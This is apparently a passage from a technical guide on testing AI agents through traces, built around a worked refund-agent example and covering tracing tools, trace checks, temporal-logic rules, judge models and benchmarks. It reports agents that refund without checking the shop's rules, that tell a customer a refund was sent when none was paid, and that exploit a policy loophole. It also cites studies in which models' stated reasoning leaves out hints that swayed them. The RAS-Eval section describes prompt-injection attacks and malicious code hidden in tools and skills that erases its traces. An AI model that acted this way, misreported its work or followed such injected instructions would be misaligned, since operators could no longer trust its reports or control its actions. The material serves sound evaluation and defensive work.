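traceparent: 00-7c1e5b20a94d4f3e8b6607d2c3f1a9e4-b3c4d5e60900f1a2-01
```

The `traceparent` header contains the version, the trace identifier, the identifier of the sending span, and flags, one of which indicates whether the sender may have recorded the trace. An optional `tracestate` header holds data for particular tracing products. A related standard adds a `baggage` header for values that a team wants every service to receive.

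With the header in place, the refunds in run D look like this:

```
execute_tool issue_refund      call_4: timeout
└─ payment-service refund      $30, completed
execute_tool issue_refund      call_5: completed
└─ payment-service refund      $30, completed
```

A completed payment under a call that timed out explains the disagreement. The nesting also helps locate the fault. Each payment has its own tool call, so the agent requested payment twice. If both payments were under one call, the agent would have requested payment once, and the duplicate would have come from the harness's network code or the payment service, either of which may retry automatically. Without shared identifiers, the tester would have to match payments to calls by order, amount and time, which would be difficult here because the two payments have the same order and amount and may be only seconds apart.

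Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data. Headers do not always work there. A tool server on the same computer may exchange messages through the program's standard input and output, which have no headers. Over the web, one long-lived request can carry several tool calls, and a header would give them all the same parent. MCP therefore lets the sender put the context inside each message, in a field called `_meta`. If the shop ran `issue_refund` on an MCP server, the request could look like this:

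```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 4,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "issue_refund",
    "arguments": {"order": 1001, "amount": 30},
    "_meta": {
      "traceparent": "00-7c1e5b20a94d4f3e8b6607d2c3f1a9e4-b3c4d5e60900f1a2-01"
    }
  }
}
```

In the Model Context Protocol, custom names in `_meta` normally begin with a domain name. SEP-414, a finalized proposal, exempts `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage` because existing software already used those names without a prefix. A library that added a prefix would have broken the link without causing an error.

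Support still depends on the software. According to Langfuse, which makes tracing tools, MCP clients and servers produce separate traces by default, and developers have to pass the context along to join them. According to the documentation of Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, version 2 of the official Python package passes the context automatically, while version 1 needs patches to its private code on the server side. The Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* says the official Ruby library guarantees that the three fields arrive unchanged.

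None of this helps if the receiving service ignores the identifier or keeps its spans private, as an outside payment company probably would. In that case, if the company offers a reference field on refunds, the shop can write the call identifier there and later compare it with the company's list of payments.

Tracing also does not prevent duplicates. To prevent them, payment services commonly accept an *idempotency key* and treat repeated requests with the same key as one request. The key has to stay the same when the agent retries. An identifier such as `call_4` is unsuitable because the second attempt in run D is `call_5`.

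### Effects outside instrumented code

The refund agent can act only through five known tools, but a coding agent with a shell tool can start almost any program on the computer. The harness's span contains only the command and the text it returned. If the command runs a script that starts two more programs and edits a file, the trace has no spans for any of that work.

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, recover such effects from the operating system. Their tool uses eBPF, a feature of Linux that runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. AgentSight collects two streams of data. It reads the traffic between the agent and the model at the functions that encrypt and decrypt it, where the text is still readable. It also records system events, such as a program starting, a file opening or a network connection. It then joins the two streams by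 three signals:

- *Process ancestry.* AgentSight records which program started which, so it can tell whether a program descends from the agent.
- *Time.* It looks for events within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a model's response.
- *Matching arguments.* It searches the system events for file names, web addresses and commands that appeared in the response.

If the model emits a command that writes `report.csv`, and 200 milliseconds later a process descended from the agent opens a file of that name, then all three signals (timing, process ancestry and file name) link the command to the file access. In one case study, AgentSight traced six coding agents working on the same repository, and the joined events showed that agents were delaying each other by locking files.

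Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without. With AgentSight, compiling a repository took 0.4% longer, exploring one took 3.4% longer and writing code took 4.9% longer. Zheng and colleagues did not measure how often the joins are correct. The joins rely on circumstantial evidence, namely time and matching text, so two tool calls that touch the same file within half a second could easily produce a wrong link.

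Delayed effects are harder to link to a decision. Suppose a developer at the shop asks a coding agent to export the refunds table every hour. The agent writes a script and schedules it with cron, the standard Linux program for timed jobs, then exits. An hour later, cron runs the script. AgentSight cannot connect the export to the request because the cron process does not descend from the agent's process and an hour is far outside the time window.

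*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) solves this by labelling processes, files and network sockets. When a process sends a new prompt to a model, AgentLoupe gives the interaction a number and labels the process with it. Child processes inherit the label. When a labelled process writes a file, AgentLoupe labels the file too, and any process that later opens or runs the file gets the label. Network sockets pass labels on in a similar way. In the example, cron opens a labelled schedule and runs a labelled script, so the export carries the number of the interaction that set it up, however long ago that was.

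AgentLoupe adds more overhead than AgentSight. Averaged over five runs, its overhead was 4.5% for exploring a repository, 7.7% for compiling one and 8.0% for writing code. AgentSight's overhead was 1.7% to 4.5% for the same tasks on the same machine.

Labels can also spread too far. Once cron has opened the labelled schedule, other jobs it starts could inherit the label even though the agent had nothing to do with them. Bao and colleagues limit the spread by giving each independent prompt a new number, with a reference to the old one, and by stopping older labels from replacing newer ones. They acknowledge that they have not measured how many links are false or missing. A process that opens a file also does not necessarily act on its contents. A label therefore gives a tester good reason to inspect an event, but is not enough evidence to fail a run. Both tools trace only the computer they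 run on, so linking a payment on another company's server to the model's decision still requires a shared identifier or a reference number.

### Does the model's reasoning explain its action?

Many models write out their reasoning before making a tool call. If the reasoning in run B contained "this refund is small, so the rules check is unnecessary", a tester would naturally take that as the explanation. Researchers call such reasoning *faithful* if it includes the factors that actually shaped the output. Wang and colleagues classify a link based on such reasoning as "declared", because the model produced the text and nobody observed the computation behind it.

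Testers often do not have the model's original reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning. Developers can request a summary, which a different model writes, and on recent models the reasoning field is empty unless they do. OpenAI's API does not return the raw reasoning of its hosted models either, and OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes summaries as the only form that users see. Google's models always return an encrypted record of the reasoning and may add a summary, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. Developers can get the full text from models with downloadable weights, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass it on from its open model. Most of the measurements below therefore come from open models, and they may not carry over to summaries.

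In one common experiment, a researcher puts a hint to the answer in a question and, if the model changes its answer to match, checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Young (2026) ran this experiment in *Lie to Me* on 12 open models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Among answers changed by the hint, the share whose reasoning acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young cites 2025 results of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

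These figures depend partly on how the researcher counts. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A simple keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so the final answer is an even poorer guide than the reasoning to what influenced the model.

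Reasoning can also mention every relevant fact without leading to the decision. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Yufeng Wang, 2026) used a poker simulator to test separately whether a model's stated decision followed from its reasoning and whether its action matched the stated decision. When the models stated the decision in a fixed format, they nearly always acted on it, with a mismatch of 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When a program extracted the decision from free text instead, the measured mismatch was 22% to 26% for the Claude and Gemini models, mainly because the reasoning mentioned several options and the program picked the wrong one.

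The step from reasoning to decision was less reliable. In one hand, Claude Haiku estimated a 42% chance of winning when it needed 16.7% to break even. It restated a rule that required a raise whenever the margin exceeded five points, but then only matched the bet. It misapplied its own rule in 218 of 1,928 decisions, and 99.5% of these errors were on the cautious side. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically cut the error rate by about half. DeepSeek-Reasoner made such errors much less often, so a tester cannot assume that one model's pattern holds for another.

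There is also evidence that some choices form before the reasoning starts. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The classifier predicted whether each model would call a tool before the model had written a word, scoring above 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then pushed the activations towards or away from a tool call, which reversed the decision in up to 79% of cases. The models' reasoning often justified the new choice. For example, Qwen3-4B was asked to play a song when its only tool set the volume. It originally explained that it could not, but after the push it gave reasons for setting the volume to 100.

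This is strong evidence that reasoning can rationalize a choice, but weaker evidence that the choice is usually settled in advance. Whether a request needs a tool is sometimes obvious, so an early prediction may partly reflect easy cases. The researchers also kept applying the push while the model was writing, so it could have affected the final decision directly.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) describes a task in which the reasoning clearly did matter. The agent moves files, some of which are locked. Occasional notices report that a file's lock has changed without giving the new setting, which the agent has to work out from the history. With reasoning, 1.4% to 2.3% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file hit a locked one, compared with 22.8% without it. Neither meaningless filler of the same length nor an accurate table of the locks brought the same benefit.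 When the researchers swapped in reasoning written for a history in which one lock was set differently, the agent acted on that reasoning, even though its own history contradicted it.

The results are consistent if reasoning matters more when the model needs it to get the task right. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) draws this point from earlier work, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the causal role of reasoning to task difficulty. In the refund agent, reasoning about how to divide a discount among several returned items probably helps determine the amount. Deciding whether to call `check_refund_rules` is much simpler and closer to the decisions that Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict in advance, so the model's stated reason for it deserves less trust.

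Testers should therefore treat a model's stated reasoning as claims to check. If the reasoning in run B contained "the rules allow this refund", the trace would show that the agent had never checked. If it contained "the rules check is unnecessary for small amounts", the tester could test this hypothesis by changing the amount and rerunning the agent. If it did not mention the rules, the tester could not conclude that the model had overlooked them, because models often leave out things that influenced their decisions. In all three cases, run B fails because the trace contains a refund but no call to `check_refund_rules`. If a team wants to test the stated decision automatically, Wang's poker results support asking for it in a fixed field, such as the amount to refund, and comparing that field with the arguments of the call.

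## Writing checks on a trace

In run B, the agent paid a refund that the shop's rules happened to allow, but it never looked at the rules. A person reading the trace can see this in seconds, but a test suite needs a program to detect it, and the instruction "check the rules before refunding" is too vague for a program to apply. It doesn't specify whether a check on another order counts, whether a check that returned "not allowed" counts, or what the verdict should be on a run with no refund.

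A tester can settle these points in a fixed order:

1. Name the event that the requirement governs, here a call to `issue_refund`.
2. Name the item that the events must share, here the order number.
3. Define success. A rules check that returned "not allowed" ran without an error, but it does not justify a refund.
4. State the relation between the events: before, after, never, or a certain number of times.
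5. Choose the record to read, which may be the trace, the state or the message to the customer.
6. Try the check on one run that should pass and one that should fail.

For the last step, Anthropic recommends keeping a reference solution, "a known working output that passes all graders". It shows that an agent can complete the task and that the checks accept a good run. A check that accepts everything would also accept the reference solution, so a known bad run such as B is just as useful.

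### Seven kinds of check

In the pseudocode below, `calls(t)` means all calls to tool `t` in the trace, and `new_refunds` means the rows that appeared in the refunds table between the first and last snapshots.

```
# 1. A required call happens
require calls(check_refund_rules) is not empty

# 2. Its arguments are right
for each r in calls(issue_refund):
    require r.order == 1001 and r.amount == 30

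# 3. One call precedes another
for each r in calls(issue_refund):
    require some c in calls(check_refund_rules) where
        c.order == r.order and c.result.allowed and c.end <= r.start

# 4. A call never happens (in a test with an order past its refund deadline)
require calls(issue_refund) is empty

# 5. The number of calls is right
require count(calls(issue_refund)) == 1

# 6. The final state is right
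require new_refunds == [ {order: 1001, amount: 30} ]

# 7. The closing message matches what happened
require amount_promised(last message) == total amount of new_refunds
```

The shop's other ordering rule, `verify_customer` before `get_order`, follows the same pattern as check 3. Check 4 belongs to a different test case. The other six give these verdicts on the four runs:

| Check | A | B | C | D |
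|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rules check happens | pass | **fail** | pass | pass |
| 2. Refund arguments | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 3. Rules check comes first | pass | **fail** | pass | pass |
| 5. One refund call | pass | pass | **fail** | **fail** |
| 6. Refunds table | pass | pass | **fail** | **fail** |
| 7. Message matches payments | pass | pass | **fail** | **fail** |

Run C passes checks 2 and 3 although it never pays the customer. Both checks apply to *every* refund call, so they also pass when there are no refund calls. A test that uses them also needs a check that requires the refund to happen, such as check 5 or 6. Check 4 passes when the agent issues no refund, even if the reason is that the agent crashed at the start. The test with the expired order should therefore also require a message that explains the refusal.

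A test suite needs cases where the agent should take an action and cases where it shouldn't. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it found that it had to include questions the model should answer without searching, because a suite that rewards only searching can produce an agent that searches for almost everything. Similarly, a shop that tests only valid refund requests could end up with an agent that approves every request.

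Argument checks often fail on details that do not matter. In one benchmark that Anthropic describes, the grader expected 96.124991… and rejected 96.12. After Anthropic fixed this and several other faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score of its model Opus 4.5 rose from 42% to 95%. For the refund agent, comparing amounts in whole cents avoids most of these failures. The tester also has to decide how to treat optional arguments. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating models and agents, lets the tester require identical arguments, require only the listed ones and allow extras, or compare just the tool's name. Allowing extras is sensible if `issue_refund` accepts an optional note, but not if an optional argument could send the money to a different card.

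When the tester does not know the right value in advance, as with traces from real customers, a weaker check can still flag an argument that appears in neither the request nor any earlier result. *trajectory-judge* (2026) classifies this as a "hallucinated argument". The check would catch a refund of $45 on order 1001 but not one of $80, because $80 is the order's total.

### The ordering rule in logical form

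The shop's central rule is that a successful rules check on an order precedes every refund of that order. Number the events of a run from 1 upwards. Let $\text{refund}(i,o)$ mean that event $i$ is a call to refund order $o$, and let $\text{allowed}(j,o)$ mean that event $j$ is a reply from `check_refund_rules` permitting a refund on $o$. The rule is then

$$\forall o\;\forall i\;\bigl[\text{refund}(i,o)\rightarrow \exists j<i:\ \text{allowed}(j,o)\bigr]$$

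Linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences of events, leaves out the numbering. It uses $G$ for "at every point" and $O$ for "at this point or some earlier one":

$$\forall o:\; G\bigl(\text{refund}(o)\rightarrow O\,\text{allowed}(o)\bigr)$$

Both halves of the rule must apply to the same order $o$. *MENTOR* (2026), which blocks tool calls that break such rules, warns that writing the variable into the formula is not enough. The condition behind each term must compare the call's own order number with $o$, or a check on order 1002 will allow a refund on order 1001. *AgentLTL* (2026) handles "for every order" by substituting each value found in the trace into the formula and checking the results one by one.

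RAS-Eval, by Fu and colleagues, evaluates LTL formulas with an existing model checker, a program that decides whether a formula holds in a given system. RAS-Eval first finds the positions where each condition is true, so the model checker receives true and false values instead of text. Run A has ten events. The permission for order 1001 arrives at event 6 and the refund call is event 7, so the formula holds. Run B has eight events. The refund call is event 5 and there is no permission anywhere in the run, so the formula fails at event 5.

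Numbering calls and replies separately matters when a model emits several calls at once. Suppose it requests the rules check and the refund in the same output, and the harness starts both. The rules check comes first in the output, but the refund begins before the rules check returns a reply. A trace check that compared only the order of the requests would pass this run, but the formula fails it.

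Run D satisfies the formula, since its one rules check precedes both refunds. If the shop wanted a fresh check for each refund, it could write

$$\forall o:\; G\bigl(\text{refund}(o)\rightarrow Y(\neg\,\text{refund}(o)\ S\ \text{allowed}(o))\bigr)$$

where $Y$ means "at the previous event" and $S$ means "since". In words, no other refund of the order has happened since the latest permission. Run D fails this version at its second refund.

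For a single rule, the short loop in check 3 works as well as the formula. Formulas become worthwhile when a team has dozens of rules and wants to reuse them across agents without rereading custom code. The harness can also check the same rule before a call and block the call if it would break the rule. *MENTOR* explains that only the results of earlier calls are available at that point. The harness can therefore use an ordering rule to block a refund, but it can check a rule about the refund's own result only after the call.

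### Counting refunds in run D

"Refund the customer once" looks like the simplest rule of all, but the verdict on run D depends on what the check counts:

```
# a. Refund calls that returned without an error
require count(r in calls(issue_refund) where r.error is none) == 1

# b. Payments for the order
require count(p in new_refunds where p.order == 1001) == 1
```

The first call timed out, so check (a) counts only the second and passes the run. The payment record contains two $30 rows, so check (b) fails the run. Check (a) misses the first payment because it excludes calls that returned an error, even though such a call can still go through.

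Check 5 also fails run D, but it counts all calls rather than payments. If the first attempt had really failed, there would be two calls but only one payment, and the customer would have the right amount. Check 5 would fail that run and check (b) would pass it. Which verdict is right depends on the requirement. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark for risky agent behavior, has a similar case in which a payment tool times out and the agent carries on as if the payment had succeeded. It labels this an error because the agent treated an unknown state as safe. A shop that wants to forbid repeating a payment of unknown status should count calls. A shop that wants to limit the money paid should count payments, because the harness's network code could also send one request twice, and the trace would then contain only one successful call.

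A tester who checks the final state still has to know which final state is right. τ-bench compares whole databases, so each task must have exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues wrote the customers' instructions to allow only one outcome, ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo, and inspected the tasks that the model rarely or never solved. Keren and colleagues report that a later review still found dozens of invalid tasks. If the refund shop let customers choose between a refund to their card and store credit, a test that did not specify the choice would need to accept both final states.

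### Matching a whole path

A tester can save the calls of one good run and compare later runs with them instead of writing separate checks. ADK's *Evaluation Criteria*, from the documentation for Google's agent-building kit, describes three ways to do this. EXACT requires the same calls with the same arguments in the same order, and no extras. IN_ORDER requires the expected calls in the expected order but allows others in between. ANY_ORDER requires only that the expected calls appear somewhere. A fourth option, constraints only, uses no saved run and tests only the shop's own requirements.

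The four options give different results on the other runs when run A is the saved run. The last two columns are variants of run A, one with an extra `get_order` call and one in which the agent checks the rules after paying.

| Match | A | B | C | D | Reads the order twice | Checks the rules after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sequence | pass | fail | fail | fail | **fail** | fail |
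| Required steps in order | pass | fail | fail | **pass** | pass | fail |
| Required steps in any order | pass | fail | fail | **pass** | pass | **pass** |
| Constraints only | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |

The bold entries are wrong verdicts by the shop's standards. An exact match rejects a harmless extra lookup. Both looser matches pass run D because its second refund counts as a permitted extra.

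An exact match works much worse when steps are independent. Suppose a customer asks about orders 1001, 1002 and 1003. The agent has to call `get_order` three times, in any of $3! = 6$ valid sequences. An exact match to one sequence rejects the other five, and so does IN_ORDER. With five lookups, there are 120 valid sequences and the test rejects 119. Because a model tends to go through a list in the same way each time, such a test may pass for months and then fail after a harmless update.

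An exact match is still useful for detecting unintended changes in established cases, which is what ADK recommends its matching modes for. A tester can treat a mismatch there simply as a reason to look at the new trace. EXACT is ADK's default, so a tester who sets only a pass mark gets the strictest mode.

The names of these modes vary between libraries. *Agent Evals*, the documentation for the LangChain agent framework, describes an "unordered" mode that sounds like ANY_ORDER but allows no extra calls. Its "superset" mode allows extras, and its "subset" mode forbids calls outside the saved list. For a rule such as requiring a policy lookup before an authorization, LangChain suggests "strict" mode, which requires the whole sequence to match. That seems stricter than necessary, because the rule concerns only two calls and check 3 covers it without fixing the order of the others.

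*AuditKIT* lets a tester list several valid routes and scores the run against one of them. This works when there are two or three routes, but writing out 120 is impractical. The toolkit also gives partial scores. *Precision* is the share of the agent's calls that match the saved run, and *recall* is the share of the saved calls that the agent made. Run B makes four calls and all four match, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 4/5. Run D makes six calls, of which five match, so its precision is 5/6 and its recall is 1. The usual combination of the two, the F1 score, is

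$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

which comes to 0.89 for run B and 0.91 for run D. A pass mark of 0.8 would accept an agent that skips the rules check and one that pays twice.

Partial scores are better for measuring progress. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, because an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. *GeoAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that analyze maps and other spatial data, reports any-order, in-order and exact scores, so a developer can tell whether an agent chose the wrong tools or only used the right ones in a different order.

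### Should a test grade the path at all?

Grading results allows for different good runs. Yao and colleagues point out that agents can take extremely diverse routes through the same task, and that comparing databases replaces slow, subjective human judgments with a fast, objective test. In its January 2026 guidance, Anthropic calls tests of a fixed sequence of tool calls "too rigid". For complex coding tasks, Mullen and Gunderman similarly prefer looser checks of whether the agent solved the problem and did so safely.

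Anthropic also describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the airline's policy to find a better solution for the customer, and the evaluation marked it as a failure. This is good evidence that tests can penalize ingenuity, but weak evidence against path checks in particular, because τ²-bench mainly grades the final database and what the agent told the customer. The task defined the correct result too narrowly. An airline might also object to an agent using the loophole.

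Other researchers count some steps as part of the task. The instructions for the judge model in *trajectory-judge* state that "a right answer reached the wrong way is still a failure", and its list of errors includes refunding without confirming eligibility, which is what run B does. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls such a run a "corrupt success", and *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one breach of procedure in 48 of 58 runs with perfect τ²-bench scores.

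A test can check the constraints and let the agent choose its own steps. This answers the complaint about rigidity, since the agent may read orders in any sequence and any number of times, and the test still fails run B. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent comes close to this, because it lists required calls without fixing their order.

The reply has limits, though, because a constraint can still prescribe a route if it names a tool when the agent only needs to establish a fact. If the shop added a second tool that returned the same refund rules, an agent that used it instead would fail check 3. The remedy is to list every call that can establish the fact, and to name a single tool only when the shop requires that tool.

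A call also does not prove that the agent used its result, as *AuditKIT* notes. The test suite therefore needs cases in which the rules allow a smaller refund than the customer wants, or no refund, so that an agent that ignored the result would refund the wrong amount.

Constraints cover only what somebody wrote down. If nobody at the shop had thought to require a rules check, run B would have passed. A comparison with a saved run would have shown that a step was missing, but reading a sample of passing traces takes less work to find such gaps than requiring every run to match a saved one exactly.

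Constraints are still the best default for a path check. For each proposed constraint, the tester can ask whether the shop would object to a run that broke it but still reached the right result. The shop would object to an unchecked refund or to reading an unverified customer's order. It would hardly object to an extra lookup, so extra lookups belong in a report on resource use. ADK, for example, reports the number of calls, the tokens and the time for every test but doesn't use them to pass or fail it.

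### Rules that need a judge model

Code is enough when the trace contains the relevant fields and the rule concerns names, numbers, order or counts, as in the first six checks. Anthropic recommends using code where possible and a judge model where necessary. A judge model is a language model that grades against written rules. Code is faster and cheaper than a judge model, and it returns the same verdict each time.

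People sometimes use a judge where code would do. For example, one of ADK's sample rules has a judge check that the agent calls a tool for finding coordinates before a tool for fetching the weather. The sample configuration asks the judge five times and takes the majority answer. Code could check the order exactly by comparing the positions of the two calls in the trace.

A judge is useful when the rule depends on the meaning of free text. For example, no field in the trace records whether the agent explained a refusal clearly or was polite to an angry customer. Anthropic advises using a separate judge for each quality and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks the evidence.

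Check 7 needs both code and a judge. The message in the four runs is "Your $30 refund is on its way", and a simple pattern can find the amount. But the pattern would miss "we've sent back the price of your mug" and misread "we can't refund the $30". A tester can have a judge extract the claim into fixed fields, such as the order, the amount and whether the message promises a payment, and then have code compare those fields with the refunds table. The judge interprets the message but does not decide whether the money moved. *MENTOR* similarly turns requests and free-text tool results into fixed forms and labels before it applies its logical rules.

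The evidence a judge sees matters as much as its skill. ADK's hallucination criterion splits the agent's answer into sentences and has a judge compare each one with the instructions, the request and the tool results. It should catch run C, where no tool result supports the promised refund. Run D would probably pass, because its message agrees with everything the model had received.

### GroundEval

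*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) describes a system that grades agents without a judge. The system is meant for agents that answer questions from company records, where a correct answer can still rely on documents that the person asking wasn't allowed to read.

The tester first runs the agent normally, and GroundEval drafts a *contract* from the trace. The contract lists what the agent must check, which evidence it may use and which limits of time and access apply. It does not prescribe a sequence of actions. A reviewer corrects the draft, and code scores later runs against it. The draft covers only what came up in the observed run, so the reviewer has to add any other rules that should apply.

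GroundEval has three kinds of question. *Perspective* questions ask what a certain employee could have known on a certain date. *Counterfactual* questions ask whether one event caused another. *Silence* questions ask whether something never happened, and the agent must search the places where a record would be before answering no. The refund agent would have to do the same before telling a customer "we have no earlier refund on file".

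Each run gets an answer score and a path score, and a penalty for forbidden access reduces their weighted sum:

$$S = \bigl(w_a S_{\text{answer}} + w_t S_{\text{path}}\bigr)(1-v)^2$$

Here $v$ is the share of violations across all tool calls. For silence questions, the answer has a weight of 0.3 and the path has a weight of 0.7. The penalty is mild when violations are rare. An agent that opens one forbidden file in 50 calls keeps 96% of its score, so a company with a strict rule about customer data would need a separate pass-or-fail check.

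Flynt tested one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 96 questions about an invented company with 72 people and 22,530 events over 60 days. One question was whether a page had been created on a given date. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and said the page did not exist. The response received 0.000 for its answer and 0.273 for its path, giving a combined score of 0.191. Two judge models, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, scored the same response 0.90 and 0.85.

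The judges saw only the question and the agent's response, not the trace or the right answer, so the result is little evidence of how well a judge would do with the trace. The agent's answer was also wrong, and comparing it with the known answer would have revealed the error without any path check. The same is true of the other two worked examples, whose answers scored 0.000 and 0.062. Flynt's argument is about right answers that rest on invalid evidence, but none of the three examples is such a case.

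With tools, the agent's average answer scores across the whole set were 0.214 for perspective questions, 0.063 for counterfactual questions and 0.359 for silence questions. Without tools, the same model scored 0.200, 0.220 and 0.487. Access to the records therefore barely helped on perspective questions and coincided with lower scores on the other two kinds, so it is hard to tell how far the questions measure good use of evidence.

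One of the examples also shows that code will apply a contract's rule consistently even when the rule is questionable. The agent was asked whether Patty, who works in human resources, could have known about a design discussion between two colleagues. It found that she had attended a meeting with both of them and answered yes. Under the contract, the correct answer was no, because her role had no access to meeting transcripts. But people can know what they heard in a meeting without being able to open the transcript.

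### RAS-Eval

RAS-Eval, Fu and colleagues' system for checking LTL formulas, evaluates an agent's actions as well as its answers. Its formulas can refer to both the tool events and the states in its record of a run. The benchmark has 200 ordinary tasks and 800 attacks. The attacks hide malicious instructions in tool results or tool descriptions, or malicious code in tools or in *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users install for an agent.

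To find out which records the checks need, the researchers took runs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the harness OpenCode and removed part of the evidence:

| Evidence available to the checks | Attacks counted as successful, all types | Malicious code in skills | Malicious code in tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool events and the state at every step | 93.8% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Tool events and the final state only | 73.9% | 20.0% | 96.5% |
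| Tool events only | 47.0% | 7.0% | 0% |

Every row covers the same runs, so the lower figures reflect attacks that the checks missed. Code hidden in a skill often cleaned up after itself, and code hidden in a tool left no sign in the calls. The last row somewhat exaggerates the weakness of tool events, because the researchers deleted the state conditions from existing formulas instead of writing new formulas for events alone. Tool events were enough for attacks that place instructions in tool results, where the first and last rows both show 90.0%.

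Fu and colleagues also compared RAS-Eval with judges that received the trace. They edited the records of finished runs by adding a false summary to the agent's answer, condensing the text or deleting the reasoning, but left every action unchanged. At least one of four such edits changed the judge model's verdict on task completion in 38.5% of runs and its verdict on security in 25.4%. For a judge that could also explore the restored files with tools, the figures were 35.1% and 40.9%. They don't report how often a judge changes its verdict when it grades the same unedited record twice, so some of these changes may be random. RAS-Eval is designed to read only events and states, so its verdicts never changed. It took about 0.3 seconds per verification, compared with 37 to 59 seconds for the judge model.

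A verdict can be stable and still wrong if the formula behind it is wrong. A language-model agent, told to allow for different valid routes, wrote the 956 formulas for the ordinary tasks. People spot-checked the formulas and revised 128, mainly because those were too strict. So writing constraints instead of sequences reduces the rigidity Anthropic warns about but does not remove it.

The researchers also had the agent write formulas for AgentDojo, an older benchmark with its own hand-written checks. The formulas and those checks agreed in 95.2% of cases on security and 84.5% on task completion. Some disagreements arose because AgentDojo required particular words in the final answer, and others because a formula accepted only one way of doing the task when another would have worked. As part of its procedure, the agent ran each task and reconsidered any formula that failed a seemingly successful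 run. Without that step, agreement on task completion fell to 80.4%.

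## Running the tests with simulated, recorded and live parts

Some of the runs that testers need to check are hard to produce. Run D happens only when the payment service records a refund and then fails to reply, which might happen at a shop once in thousands of requests. Testers therefore replace parts of the agent or its surroundings with parts they control, and what a passing test proves depends on which parts were real. A *mock* stands in for a model or a tool and returns answers the tester has fixed in advance.

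| Model | Tools | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mocked | Real, with test data | The harness carries out calls correctly and the tools have the right effects | Whether the model would make those calls |
| Real | Mocked | The model makes the right calls, given those results | Whether the calls have the right effects |
| Real | Real, in a sandbox | The parts work together | Conditions that the sandbox lacks |

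With a mocked model, the tester writes the model's outputs. For run A, the script contains five tool calls and a stop, and the harness runs the calls on a test database. If the harness gets the conversion to cents wrong, the test fails within a second and without any model fees. The test can't reveal bad decisions by the real model, because the tester made all the decisions. But the tester can script a bad decision on purpose, such as requesting a refund on an expired order, to check whether `issue_refund` rejects it. A good real model might almost never make that request.

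With a real model and mocked tools, the shop can have `check_refund_rules` return "not allowed" and see whether the model requests a refund anyway. No money can move, so the shop can repeat the test thousands of times. However, a mocked `issue_refund` that returns "completed" adds no row, so the final-state check has nothing to read. Mocks also go out of date. If the real rules tool starts returning amounts in cents while the mock still returns dollars, the tests will still pass, but the live agent may pay a hundred times too much.

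Fixed answers also don't react to what the agent does. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) therefore uses a language model to write tool results that suit each scenario, for 281 tools from a real catalogue. It avoids the live tools because they limit the number of requests, could change real customers' data and often have no separate test environment. A tool simulated this way may contradict itself, for instance by listing a refund in one reply and omitting it in the next. For the shop's five tools, a small program that keeps its data in a real table would be more dependable.

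A *sandbox* is an isolated copy of the agent's surroundings, such as a copy of the shop's database connected to the payment company's test mode. Every check can run in it, including comparing the refunds table before and after. The customer is usually still simulated. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models with 451 people in the role of customer on the same 165 τ-bench tasks. The models gave more information at the start than the people did and objected less when a conversation went wrong, which can change how often the agent succeeds. Real customers will probably be harder to serve than the simulated ones a shop tests with.

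### The BMW and Amazon Web Services study

The January 2026 paper by Kohl and colleagues adapts ordinary software testing to agents by combining traces with a mocked model and assertions. The mocked model makes the agent's behavior repeatable, and the assertions compare the trace with what the developers expected. A failed assertion stops the automatic release of the new version.

They arrange the tests in a *test pyramid*, an established scheme with many cheap tests at the bottom and a few expensive ones at the top. Their example is a user who asks for events in Munich next week:

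1. *Component tests* call the search tool directly and check that it returns plausible events.
2. *Interaction tests* mock the model, so that it always requests a search for Munich, and check that the agent calls the tool with the right city and date.
3. *Acceptance tests* send the user's question through the complete system, including the web service around the agent.

Each layer runs only if the one below it has passed, so a broken search tool doesn't use up an expensive full test.

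One of the two case studies is a prototype assistant for drivers. In one test, a customer called John Doe gives a new phone number, and the assertions require the agent to look him up and then call the update tool with that number. Because the assertions check the tool calls and not the reply, the developers can reuse the test in another language by translating the customer's message. Another test mixes mocked and real outputs. The greeting and a vehicle diagnosis are scripted, so the real model always takes over in the same situation, when the customer asks for winter tires next Monday. The assertions require the model to list the available appointments and book one for the tires.

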